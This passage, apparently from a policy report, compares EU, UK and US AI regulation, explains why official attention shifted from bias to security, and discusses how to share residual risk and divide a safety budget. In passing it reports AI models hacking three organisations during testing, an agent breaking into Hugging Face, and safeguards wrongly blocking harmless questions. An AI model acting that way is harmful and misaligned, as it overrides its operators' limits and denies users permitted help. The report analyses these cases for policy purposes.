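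Britain relies heavily on sector regulators, and some harms aren't clearly covered by any of them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some AI harms, but that no single body co-ordinates their work, so some people can't get redress. The committee heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

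### Where the main failures fall

| Failure | EU high-risk uses | EU code of practice | California's frontier law | FDA drug guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Counts as inaccuracy | Possible cause of a systemic risk | Usually outside | Counts if it affects a decision |
| Bias | Checks on data | Possible cause of a systemic risk | Outside | Counts if it affects a decision |
| Data poisoning | Named in Article 15 | Checks for tampering | Only if it leads to a listed catastrophe | Not scored separately |
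| Attacks on a model | Named in Article 15 | Safeguards must withstand them | Only if they lead to a listed catastrophe | Not scored separately |

The biggest gap is in the rules for ordinary products. Suppose a prompt injection makes a shop's email assistant leak customers' account data. The AI Act doesn't class answering email as a high-risk use, so it doesn't require the shop to test the assistant for prompt injection. The developer of the underlying model has to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, but a leak from one shop is far smaller. Privacy law does require the shop to keep personal data reasonably secure.

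The Act leaves the same gap for a general chatbot that invents a court case. It requires the chatbot's maker to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but sets no limit on how often the chatbot can be wrong.

### How a small inspectorate chooses its cases

Even when a law covers a failure, inspectors may never look for it. Regulators with too few staff often use risk-based regulation, which the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin analysed in articles from 2010 onwards. The regulator decides what it wants to prevent and how much failure it will tolerate. It then scores each company or site by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and sends inspectors mainly to those with the highest scores.

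Inspecting the companies with the highest risk scores is usually better than inspecting everyone equally or reacting to the latest scandal. But Black and Baldwin pointed out that the scores tend to reflect familiar risks and to rate companies one at a time, so a regulator can miss new dangers and harms that build up across a whole industry. Many small harms are especially hard to catch, because none of the companies responsible scores high enough to be inspected. Companies that realise this have less reason to obey the rules.

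Suppose each inspection removes a fifth of the harm a company causes. Five AI developers each cause £10 million of harm a year, and 20,000 employers with biased hiring software each cause £5,000. Together, the employers cause £100 million of harm, twice as much as the developers. But an inspection prevents £2 million of harm at a developer and only £1,000 at an employer, so it makes sense not to inspect employers one by one.

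The answer changes if ten vendors each supply a tenth of the hiring software. Each vendor's product then accounts for £10 million of harm, and inspecting a vendor does as much good as inspecting a developer. The regulator would miss this if it scored only employers.

Baldwin and Black also considered cheaper ways of dealing with low-scoring risks, such as random checks, inspections on a single theme and information campaigns. Random checks also help a regulator find out whether its low scores were right, which it can't do if it visits only high-scoring companies.

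The EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on how well its inspectors choose their priorities. But the rules already direct them towards a few large companies. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they said they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff. The office has 38 safety staff, or between two and eight for each company.

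That ratio could get much worse. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. With 200 models, each member of the safety staff would cover about five. The chairs asked the Commission to raise the threshold or replace it with measures of capability, and to make clear that the office would concentrate on risks specific to the frontier. They also warned that urgent deadlines left nobody at the office to watch for new developments, a weakness that Black and Baldwin described.

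The omnibus has given the office more AI systems to supervise. Cuatrecasas reports that it alone now supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include systems used by the police, border authorities and banks. The office therefore has to weigh everyday failures in popular chatbots against risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

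National equality bodies could look into some of the smaller harms. Under the omnibus, they can request documents about an AI system from the authority that supervises it, and that authority has to get them from the company if necessary. An equality body could use this power to follow up a few complaints about a hiring tool, even though no AI inspector would make them a priority. But companies don't have to produce most of the documents on such tools until December 2027.

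### Britain's missing thresholds

Risk-based regulation requires somebody to decide how much harm is tolerable, and Britain has not done this for frontier AI. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety.

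British factories have had thresholds for intolerable risk for decades. As a guideline, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. A plant manager can dispute the estimate for a particular machine but knows where the limit is, whereas AI developers have no comparable limit.

A threshold would have little effect without some of the committee's other proposals. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary co-operation, so it can't insist on testing a model before release. The government also lacks the power to halt a deployment, and companies don't have to report incidents. The committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, a concern that applies especially to models anyone can download.

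The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. At present the companies largely decide, and their limits can be very high. For example, one limit in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote on 30 November that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the principles in the report (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

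Parliament couldn't copy HSE's figures for every AI risk. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from past failures, but there is no such record for AI-assisted biological weapons. A threshold for that risk would have to depend on something testers can observe, as the capability tiers in the EU's code do. Everyday failures are easier to measure. Parliament could set a maximum gap between groups for hiring tools, or a maximum error rate for software that recommends drug doses, and inspectors could check both with existing tests.

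## Why did official attention move from bias towards security after 2025?

Political decisions started the shift, and security incidents later reinforced it. Britain took bias off its AI institute's agenda in February 2025. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. Neither government argued that AI discrimination had become rarer or less harmful. The best-known cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems came about a year after the White House's decision.

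### Britain's institute drops bias

On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

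People disagree about how much this changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and told the UK Parliament that it had never centred on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". A spokesperson for Kyle's department told UKTN (2025) that bias had never been a priority there. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the government had previously committed to tackling such harms through its own institute (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

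Both accounts could be true, because a subject can be part of an institute's remit without being a priority. Staff can still return to a low-priority subject when new evidence appears, but they will find that harder if a minister has publicly excluded it.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. His own department would deal with bias, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that had offered companies up to £400,000 in 2023. The institute has £66 million a year. The competition is only part of the department's effort, but the comparison suggests that responsibility for bias moved away from most of the money and technical staff.

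Kyle's new remit for the institute follows the existing division of work within government more closely than it follows the severity of each harm. It includes fraud, although fraud would probably fail OpenAI's severity test and the panel of 272 experts ranked it outside the top five. Police and intelligence agencies already deal with fraud, as they do with weapons and cyberattacks. Discrimination in hiring is also unlawful in Britain, but its victims usually go to an employment tribunal.

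### Washington edits the checklist

The American change came in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The stated aim was to protect free speech and ensure that AI bought by the government reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

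The instruction is narrower than it sounds, because it doesn't mention fairness, discrimination or statistical bias. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) says that version 1.0 of the framework includes fairness, "with managed harmful bias", in its definition of trustworthy AI. The framework's clearest reference to DEI is about who works on AI risks, rather than how a system treats people. NIST could delete that reference and still ask a bank to compare its model's error rates between groups, and it could keep its guidance on hallucination.

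The framework is voluntary, but many companies base their own rules on it. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that these companies may have to supplement it if they want to keep managing the risks that NIST removes. A careful company will do so, but one that uses the framework as a checklist may stop doing a test once NIST removes it.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comments. A diagram published with it shows the same four functions as version 1.0: govern, map, measure and manage. In version 1.0, organisations' tasks under "measure" include evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. Keeping that task in the final version will matter more than how often the document mentions DEI, because a company that never measures unequal error rates has no data on them to use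 when it ranks its risks.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)), and NIST has been updating its communications to match. The Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order covers websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged.

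The documents that use the new term also cover ordinary systems, not only superhuman machines. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, uses it for systems that detect fraud or answer customers. Guidance for bank examiners from the OCC (2026) also covers AI that helps decide who gets credit. It has separate sections on privacy, cybersecurity and operational resilience, but none with fairness in its title. Discrimination in lending is still illegal, so examiners could consider it under "compliance", but that makes it easier to overlook than a risk with its own heading.

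NIST's other recent work has mostly concerned security. In April 2026 it began a guide for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's November draft on adversarial attacks focuses on AI agents. The same month, the agency asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on how to measure uplift, the extra ability that AI gives its users.

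### Access before release

The US government also began to influence which models companies could release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

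Outsiders know little about how the government tests these models. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies to find out (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then handed over 132 pages of records, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

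Some of this should stay secret, because a company that knew the questions in a hacking test could train its model on them, and an attacker might learn something from the answers. Those reasons don't apply to a list of the risks that can delay a release. OpenAI publishes its list and its thresholds, so people can at least argue about whether persuasion belongs on it. Nobody outside the American system can tell whether a model's severe bias would delay its release.

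### Which came first, the policy or the evidence?

| Date | Change in priorities | Evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain renames its institute and excludes bias | Kyle cites rising capabilities |
| July 2025 | White House tells NIST to remove references to DEI and misinformation | – |
| Late 2025 | – | Attackers use Claude Code in a series of cyberattacks |
| June 2026 | US government seeks early access to frontier models | – |
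| July 2026 | – | An agent running on OpenAI models breaks into Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three organisations |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | OpenAI can't rule out Critical hacking ability |
| October 2026 | US agencies publish advice on incidents involving agents | – |
| December 2026 | NIST publishes its draft framework | – |

The 2026 incidents help explain what followed the 2025 decisions, though they can't have caused the decisions themselves. *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an "intentional global slowdown" of AI development, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A month later, NIST and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and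 test agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) says the advice is mainly for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards that work on long tasks with little supervision. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed had also happened during testing.

Even so, some of this work had begun before the incidents. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May 2026, about two months before the disclosures. The Action Plan prompted the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The White House had therefore asked for more work on incidents in the same plan that directed NIST to remove references to DEI. The workshop report covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, so "security" in these documents includes some failures with no attacker.

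Security concerns can explain most of what governments added to their lists, but explaining what the White House removed requires looking at the argument over bias. Evidence that hacking has become more dangerous is a good reason to hire more hacking experts or move some from other work, but not to delete a few references from a voluntary framework, since that frees hardly any staff or money.

### What counts as bias?

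Researchers who test hiring software use "bias" to mean an unjustified difference in how a system treats people. The Trump administration has been more concerned with political bias in what chatbots write. Under a July 2025 order on the language models that federal agencies buy, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless a user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* explains that the order leaves developers some freedom in how they comply.

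The order's best example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Those users were right to complain, because an attempt to make the pictures more diverse had made them inaccurate. The order also requires models' answers to indicate uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. Kalai and colleagues recommend much the same remedy for hallucination, so this requirement would help with an everyday failure that neither party defends.

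The disagreement is sharper over laws on discrimination. In 2024 Colorado passed the best-known American state law on AI discrimination. It requires developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the state's lawmakers postponed it until June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump criticised it in an executive order against state regulation of AI, warning that it "may even force AI models to produce false results".

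The president's criticism is partly right, because a law that demanded equal error rates could force companies to make worse predictions, as in the earlier example of the insurer's fraud detector. But Colorado's lawmakers had defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differences in treatment or impact, and they required reasonable care, not equal error rates.

Political disagreement about bias is a poor reason to stop measuring it, because people on both sides need the same test. A civil rights lawyer might object most to the older hiring model that favoured White names, and a critic of DEI to the newer ones that favoured Black names, but neither would have known about the problem if Gao and colleagues had not tested the models.

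Ministers may still have wanted to keep the British institute out of the argument over bias. The institute depends on the co-operation of companies, most of them American, and a public ruling on what counts as bias could make that co-operation harder to get. Hardly anyone, by contrast, objects to testing whether a model will explain how to produce anthrax.

### The case for concentrating on security

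The best argument for the British decision is that some experts are much harder to replace than others, which can be true even if discrimination is important. Many universities could repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment with made-up job applications. Testing whether an unreleased model can help build a biological weapon requires early access, secure computers and knowledge that governments classify. If the institute moved ten of its technical staff from weapons to hiring bias, they would do work that academics could do, and probably nobody would take over their weapons work.

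This argument is stronger because some harms can't be undone. A company can retrain a biased model and offer rejected applicants another interview, although someone who missed out on a job five years ago has still lost five years of pay and experience. But nothing can be done for people killed by an engineered virus, even if the government that failed to prevent its release prevents the next one.

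The argument depends on somebody else working on bias with enough money and access. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for this work outside the institute. More than a year later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body co-ordinated the British regulators that deal with harms from AI. Academics also can't test a company's private hiring system as easily as a public chatbot.

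### The case for continuing to measure bias

Discrimination is already happening. In a longer statement published by UKAuthority, the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the International AI Safety Report describes harms from bias as well established. Kyle's letter cited the same report's warning that AI models themselves, not only the people who misuse them, might become dangerous. The report supports both statements, but it doesn't say which problem a government should spend money on.

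Discrimination is also unusually easy to overlook, because a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection. Suppose that an employer's software selects 22 percent of applicants from one group for a call and 20 percent of equally qualified applicants from another. A researcher would need records of about 6,500 applicants from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, which is more than any applicant and most employers have.

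Once people stop measuring bias, the number of known cases will probably fall, and officials may take the fall as proof that they were right to give bias a low priority. Dangerous weapons capabilities can also go undetected if nobody tests for them, but the problem is milder there because a successful attack would eventually be obvious, whereas a two-point gap in hiring could last unnoticed for decades.

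Security controls can also treat people unequally, as Claude Fable 5's safeguards did when they blocked harmless questions about Iraqi Arabic. An institute that tested only whether the safeguards stopped attackers would have credited them for blocking more requests. Testers need to look for bias even if they only have to decide whether a security measure is worth having.

The two arguments conflict less over small projects than over large ones. Swapping names on applications is easy to automate, and an institute that already has access to a new model could do it without giving up much weapons research. A full investigation of discrimination by employers, with interviews and access to company records, would take far more staff, so the argument about scarce experts would apply fully.

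### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Some critics of research on catastrophic risk say it distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The participants then rated how much various risks worried them.

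In an online survey, headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry, at least over the few minutes the survey took. Years of news coverage could still have a different effect.

Government departments are in a different position, because staff who spend the day on cyberattacks can't also spend it on hiring software. Whether security work crowds out work on bias depends on whether the total budget is fixed. Work on bias lost a great deal if the AI Security Institute's additional £120 million would otherwise have gone to other AI regulators, but nothing if it would have gone to roads. The experiments don't show where the money would have gone.

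### Where bias stayed on the list

The shift happened mostly in the British government and the American federal government. EU law still treats discrimination as a harm to fundamental rights, even though lawmakers postponed the main rules on hiring software. Some American states strengthened their rules against AI discrimination while the federal government was changing course. California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring decisions took effect in October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups.

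The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws it considers excessive. The Action Plan, quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, opposes giving federal AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws". The passage defines neither term, so a state can't easily tell how much funding a law on hiring software might cost it. Arnold & Porter doubted in 2025 that the administration could free companies from the growing number of state and local rules, let alone foreign ones. A company that sells hiring software to employers in Illinois therefore has a legal reason to test it for discrimination, whatever NIST puts in its framework.

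## Who should bear the risk that remains?

Following a ranking can prevent as many harms as possible and still leave the same people with most of the harms that remain. Comparing a system's error rates between groups can reveal this pattern but not whether it is fair. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a Dutch case in which officials wrongly concluded that thousands of families were defrauding the childcare benefits system. The families lost money, and some of the harm came from unequal treatment.

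Suppose an agency uses AI to check benefit claims from 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 belong to a disadvantaged group. It can afford only one of two plans. Plan A prevents 1,000 wrongful refusals, 100 of them in the disadvantaged group. Plan B prevents 700, all in that group.

| Wrongful refusals | Now | After Plan A | After Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group (10,000 people) | 1,000 (10%) | 900 (9%) | 300 (3%) |
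| Everyone else (90,000 people) | 2,700 (3%) | 1,800 (2%) | 2,700 (3%) |
| Total | 3,700 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

### Counting every refusal equally

Plan A leaves 300 fewer people wrongly refused, a strong argument in its favor. The economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of a society before they knew their own place in it, with an equal chance of being anyone. They would choose the rules with the highest expected well-being, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains. If every refusal does the same harm, a claimant in that position would pick A, because it gives them a 2.7 percent chance of a wrongful refusal rather than 3 percent.

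But minimising the total ignores how heavily the risk falls on any one person. The encyclopedia compares giving one person a 90 percent chance of being killed with giving each of 100 people a 1 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would give one person the 90 percent chance. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a choice like Harsanyi's, except that people know nothing about their chances of ending up in each position. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Here they would choose Plan B, because the people most at risk face a 3 percent risk under B and a 9 percent risk under A.

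The total also depends on what the agency counts. A refusal might mean a few difficult weeks for someone with savings and eviction for someone without. If refusals do 1.6 times as much harm in the disadvantaged group, Plan B prevents more harm in total, and someone who cares only about the total should choose it. Counting money can have the opposite effect. Cost-benefit analysis puts a higher value on reducing a richer person's risk of death, according to *Prioritarianism and Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2022). Methods that add up well-being are far less sensitive to income.

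### Giving extra weight to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, applies it to government policies that reduce the risk of death. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's expected lifetime well-being. Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026) describes Adler's preferred method, which first adjusts those figures so that gains at low levels of well-being count for more.

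In the benefits example, let a refusal in the disadvantaged group count *w* times as much as any other. The value of each plan is then:

- Plan A: 900 + 100*w*
- Plan B: 700*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 1.5, and B is better when *w* is higher. The numbers still matter, because if B prevented only 300 refusals, B would be better only if *w* exceeded 4.5.

One way to choose a value for *w* is to decide how much priority the worse off should have in general. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) includes a family of prioritarian methods that set this priority with a parameter, γ. In the standard version, a small gain in well-being counts 2^γ times as much for one person as for another with twice the lifetime well-being. A γ of 0 gives them equal weight, and a γ of 1 gives the worse-off person double weight. If people in the disadvantaged group have half the lifetime well-being of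 other claimants, and a refusal would lower any claimant's well-being by the same amount, Plan B ranks higher once γ exceeds about 0.58.

Adler measures well-being over a whole life, so a medical student with no money this year would not necessarily count as badly off. Giving everyone in a group the same extra weight is much cruder, because it includes the group's best-off members and leaves out poor people outside it. An agency with reliable information about hardship should base the weights on that instead.

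Prioritarianism can give strange advice when a choice affects only one person. Suppose a patient's lifetime well-being will be 50 without a treatment and has an equal chance of being 20 or 90 with it. The average with treatment is 55, so the patient has a good reason to accept. But a prioritarian who takes the square root of each outcome before averaging gets 6.98 with treatment and 7.07 without, so would advise against it. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* calls this kind of problem an insensitivity to "prudential justifications", and also objects that prioritarianism neglects people's competing claims. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible response to the fact that people lead separate lives. The problem with one-person choices matters less to the benefits agency, since its two plans help different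 people.

### Limits that savings elsewhere can't buy out

Even with a large *w*, preventing enough refusals elsewhere would justify leaving the disadvantaged group's risk as it is. Someone who thinks claimants have a right to protection may want a fixed limit instead, such as a promise that no group's rate of wrongful refusals will exceed 5 percent, which would rule out Plan A. The best argument for such a limit is that the gains and losses go to different people. A woman who loses her income because her group's errors were expensive to fix gets nothing from the 900 refusals the agency prevented elsewhere.

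It is hard to say where the limit should be. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. If any increase in risk counts, nobody may drive through a town. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates no right. Nozick doubted that any such threshold was credible, because stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. The other is to allow exceptions but require compensation for each, which might leave every driver owing a tiny sum to everyone along the road.

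A fixed limit can also rule out a plan that would prevent far more refusals. Suppose the agency finds a Plan C that prevents 1,980 refusals, including 480 in the disadvantaged group. That group's rate would fall to 5.2 percent, just above the limit, so the agency would have to choose B, which prevents 1,280 fewer. A limit is easier to defend when it covers very serious harm, such as losing one's only income before a person has checked the decision.

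### A say for the people exposed

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) suggests starting by asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides. In the example, claimants are exposed, taxpayers may benefit from cheaper checks, and the agency decides. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts see a similar split across AI, where the people most exposed are mostly not those most responsible.

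Claimants should take part because they know things that the agency's data may not show, such as how quickly a missed payment leads to eviction. Officials who bear none of the risk also have less reason to ask about these things. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper about autonomous robots, argues that whether a residual risk is justified depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get redress.

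But giving people a say can mean anything from consulting them to giving them a veto. If everyone exposed to a risk had a veto, one resident could stop all driving in a town. A majority vote could leave the disadvantaged group worse off, since 90,000 of the 100,000 claimants have a selfish reason to prefer Plan A. Agreement isn't always good evidence of fairness because, as Van Lier and colleagues point out, people may accept a technology because they lack information or realistic alternatives.

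Elected lawmakers have a better claim to set *w* than the software company or the agency, because they answer to both groups, although they too may neglect a group with few votes. The company has no authority to decide whose losses count for more, and the agency may save money whenever it refuses a claim. Lawmakers should hear from claimants first and give their reasons publicly. They don't have to agree on an exact number, because a lawmaker who favours a weight of 2 and one who favours 5 would both choose Plan B. Discrimination law may restrict weights based on ethnicity, which is another reason to base them on hardship. Refusing to set any weight has the same effect as setting *w* at 1.

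### AI Harmonics

Vei and colleagues tried to build the distribution of harm into a risk score that needs no numerical weights. Their method, AI Harmonics, uses a set of incidents, the type of harm in each, the groups harmed, and a ranking of those groups by severity. They demonstrated it on 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024 for AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Their ranking, which they describe as illustrative, was:

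1. Artists and content creators
2. Subjects
3. Businesses
4. Investors
5. Workers
6. Users
7. Vulnerable groups
8. Government and the public sector
9. The general public

For each type of harm, the researchers calculate the share of annotations that involve each group. They plot the running total of these shares against the groups' ranks, and the area under the curve is the index. With nine groups, the area simplifies to:

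- Index = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

A type of harm that affects only workers would score 0.5, and one that affects only the general public would score 0.94. Political and economic harm had the highest score, 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm had the lowest, 0.51.

These results held up under some changes to the data and the ranking. Swapping neighbouring groups up to five times barely changed the order of the harms, and randomly deleting 80 percent of the annotations did not change the highest and lowest types.

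Larger changes to the ranking matter much more. Political and economic harm can score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order of the groups, and the illustrative ranking puts it near the top of that range. Ranking vulnerable groups first would raise the score for physical harm, which affects them more often than it affects any other group. So although the method doesn't require a number like *w*, somebody still has to decide whose harm is worse.

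The index also doesn't measure how concentrated a harm is, although Vei and colleagues present it as a measure of concentration. A harm split equally between artists and the general public has an average rank of 5, so it scores 0.5, the same as one that falls entirely on workers. Because the index uses shares, a type of harm with ten incidents can outrank one with a thousand. The index also ranks who is harmed, not how badly, so a user's death counts the same as a user's minor injury.

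Because the index uses shares, an agency could even improve its score by doing more harm. If the benefits agency wrongly refused more people outside the disadvantaged group, a smaller share of its errors would fall on that higher-ranked group, and its score would improve. Vei and colleagues say the method also works with severity ratings for each incident instead of group ranks. Those ratings would distinguish a death from a minor injury, but the index would no longer account for who was harmed. A table of the number of people harmed, by group and severity, would be more useful to someone choosing between plans A and B.

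### Choosing a risk and having it imposed

Two people who face the same chance of the same harm can have very different complaints about it, depending on whether they knew about the risk and could refuse it. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a court filing chooses to risk an invented citation. The client accepts that risk too if they know about the chatbot and agree to its use, but if they don't know, the lawyer imposes it on them. A benefits claimant may know how the agency's software works and still have no choice, because no other agency pays the benefit.

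A consent tick-box on the claim form wouldn't change this. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) uses the term "manufactured consent" for cases where an organisation meets the legal requirements but people have no meaningful choice or power to negotiate.

Since nobody can get consent for every small risk, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that fair exchange can sometimes justify imposing small risks without it. Drivers endanger one another, but each also gets to drive. The exposed person must benefit from the system as a whole, though the benefit can differ in kind from the risk. Patients whose records help train a diagnostic model might accept a small risk to their privacy if the hospital later uses the model to treat them. They have a stronger complaint if the hospital sells the model and only patients elsewhere benefit.

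This is a reason to rank an imposed risk above a chosen one when the expected harm is similar. But the choice has to be real. A teenager who opens a companion chatbot every night has chosen to use it, but probably without understanding that they could become dependent on it.

### Compensation for the people left exposed

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who doesn't fly and loses an arm when part of an aeroplane falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. One policy would pay each of them $0.50 in advance and nothing more. Another would pay $500,000, enough to make up for the harm, to each person who is injured. With ten injuries expected, both policies would cost about $5 million.

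A moral theory based only on people's prospects beforehand can't explain why Jeb should get the $500,000, because both payments are worth $0.50 to him before the accident. If the advance payment rose to $1, a person who was indifferent to risk would prefer it. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb afterwards that the dollar had settled the matter. Defenders of such theories can reply that people have a separate duty to help anyone who is badly hurt. Endörfer answers that a ride to hospital would still leave Jeb far worse off than the full payment. And if the duty to help were as generous as full compensation, theories that focus on the eventual victims could permit air travel too, so theories based on prospects would lose their main advantage.

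The same choice arises in the benefits example. If a wrongful refusal costs a claimant £2,000, Plan B's 3,000 wrongful refusals leave £6 million of losses. The agency could pay £60 to each of the 100,000 claimants or £2,000 to each of the 3,000 it wrongly refuses. Paying the 3,000 is clearly better, as long as the agency can find them. If only one in five appeals successfully, 2,400 people get nothing. Having to pay from its own budget would also give the agency a reason to make fewer mistakes, though that reason is weaker if most victims never claim.

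Money is only part of what a wrongly refused claimant needs. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of redress, which in this case might be:

- Recourse, which stops the harm: payments continue while somebody reviews the decision.
- Repair, which restores the earlier situation: the agency pays the missing money and deletes any fraud flag.
- Reparation, which compensates for the harm: the agency pays for the costs of an eviction.
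- Prevention, which stops the harm before it occurs: the agency corrects the system before it refuses anyone else.

Recourse is most urgent for people without savings, because a payment six months later can't undo an eviction. Recourse requires the agency to tell people that it has refused them, why it did so, and how to challenge the decision.

Compensation works badly when nobody can identify the victims. An audit can show that hiring software calls back one group less often than another without showing which rejected applicants would otherwise have been called. A court could divide a payment among all of them, but each would get very little, including those who missed out on a job. Preventing such failures therefore deserves higher priority than preventing equally large ones whose victims can be found and compensated.

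## How should a limited budget be divided when the probabilities are uncertain?

A limited budget should go to the combination of controls that prevents the most harm, even if it doesn't address the largest risk. When nobody knows how likely a harm is, the money can also pay for better evidence, the ability to respond later, or faster recovery. But recovery from some harms may be impossible, and people disagree about how many AI risks are of this kind.

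### Four controls and £800,000

A benefits office has £800,000 to spend this year on making its AI system safer. It can buy any of four controls, but has to buy each one whole. These figures are invented:

| Failure | Expected harm | Cost of control | Harm prevented | Prevented per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | £4m | £600,000 | £1m | £1.67 |
| Prompt injection | £1.5m | £300,000 | £0.6m | £2.00 |
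| Unequal errors | £1.2m | £400,000 | £0.6m | £1.50 |
| Data poisoning | £0.5m | £100,000 | £0.3m | £3.00 |

An official who starts with the largest risk buys the hallucination control. That leaves £200,000, which is too little for either of the next two controls, so the official buys the one for poisoning and has £100,000 left over. Together the two controls prevent £1.3m of harm. The other plan is to skip the hallucination control and buy the remaining three, which cost exactly £800,000 and prevent £1.5m of harm. This is the best the office can do, even though hallucination causes more harm than the other three failures combined.

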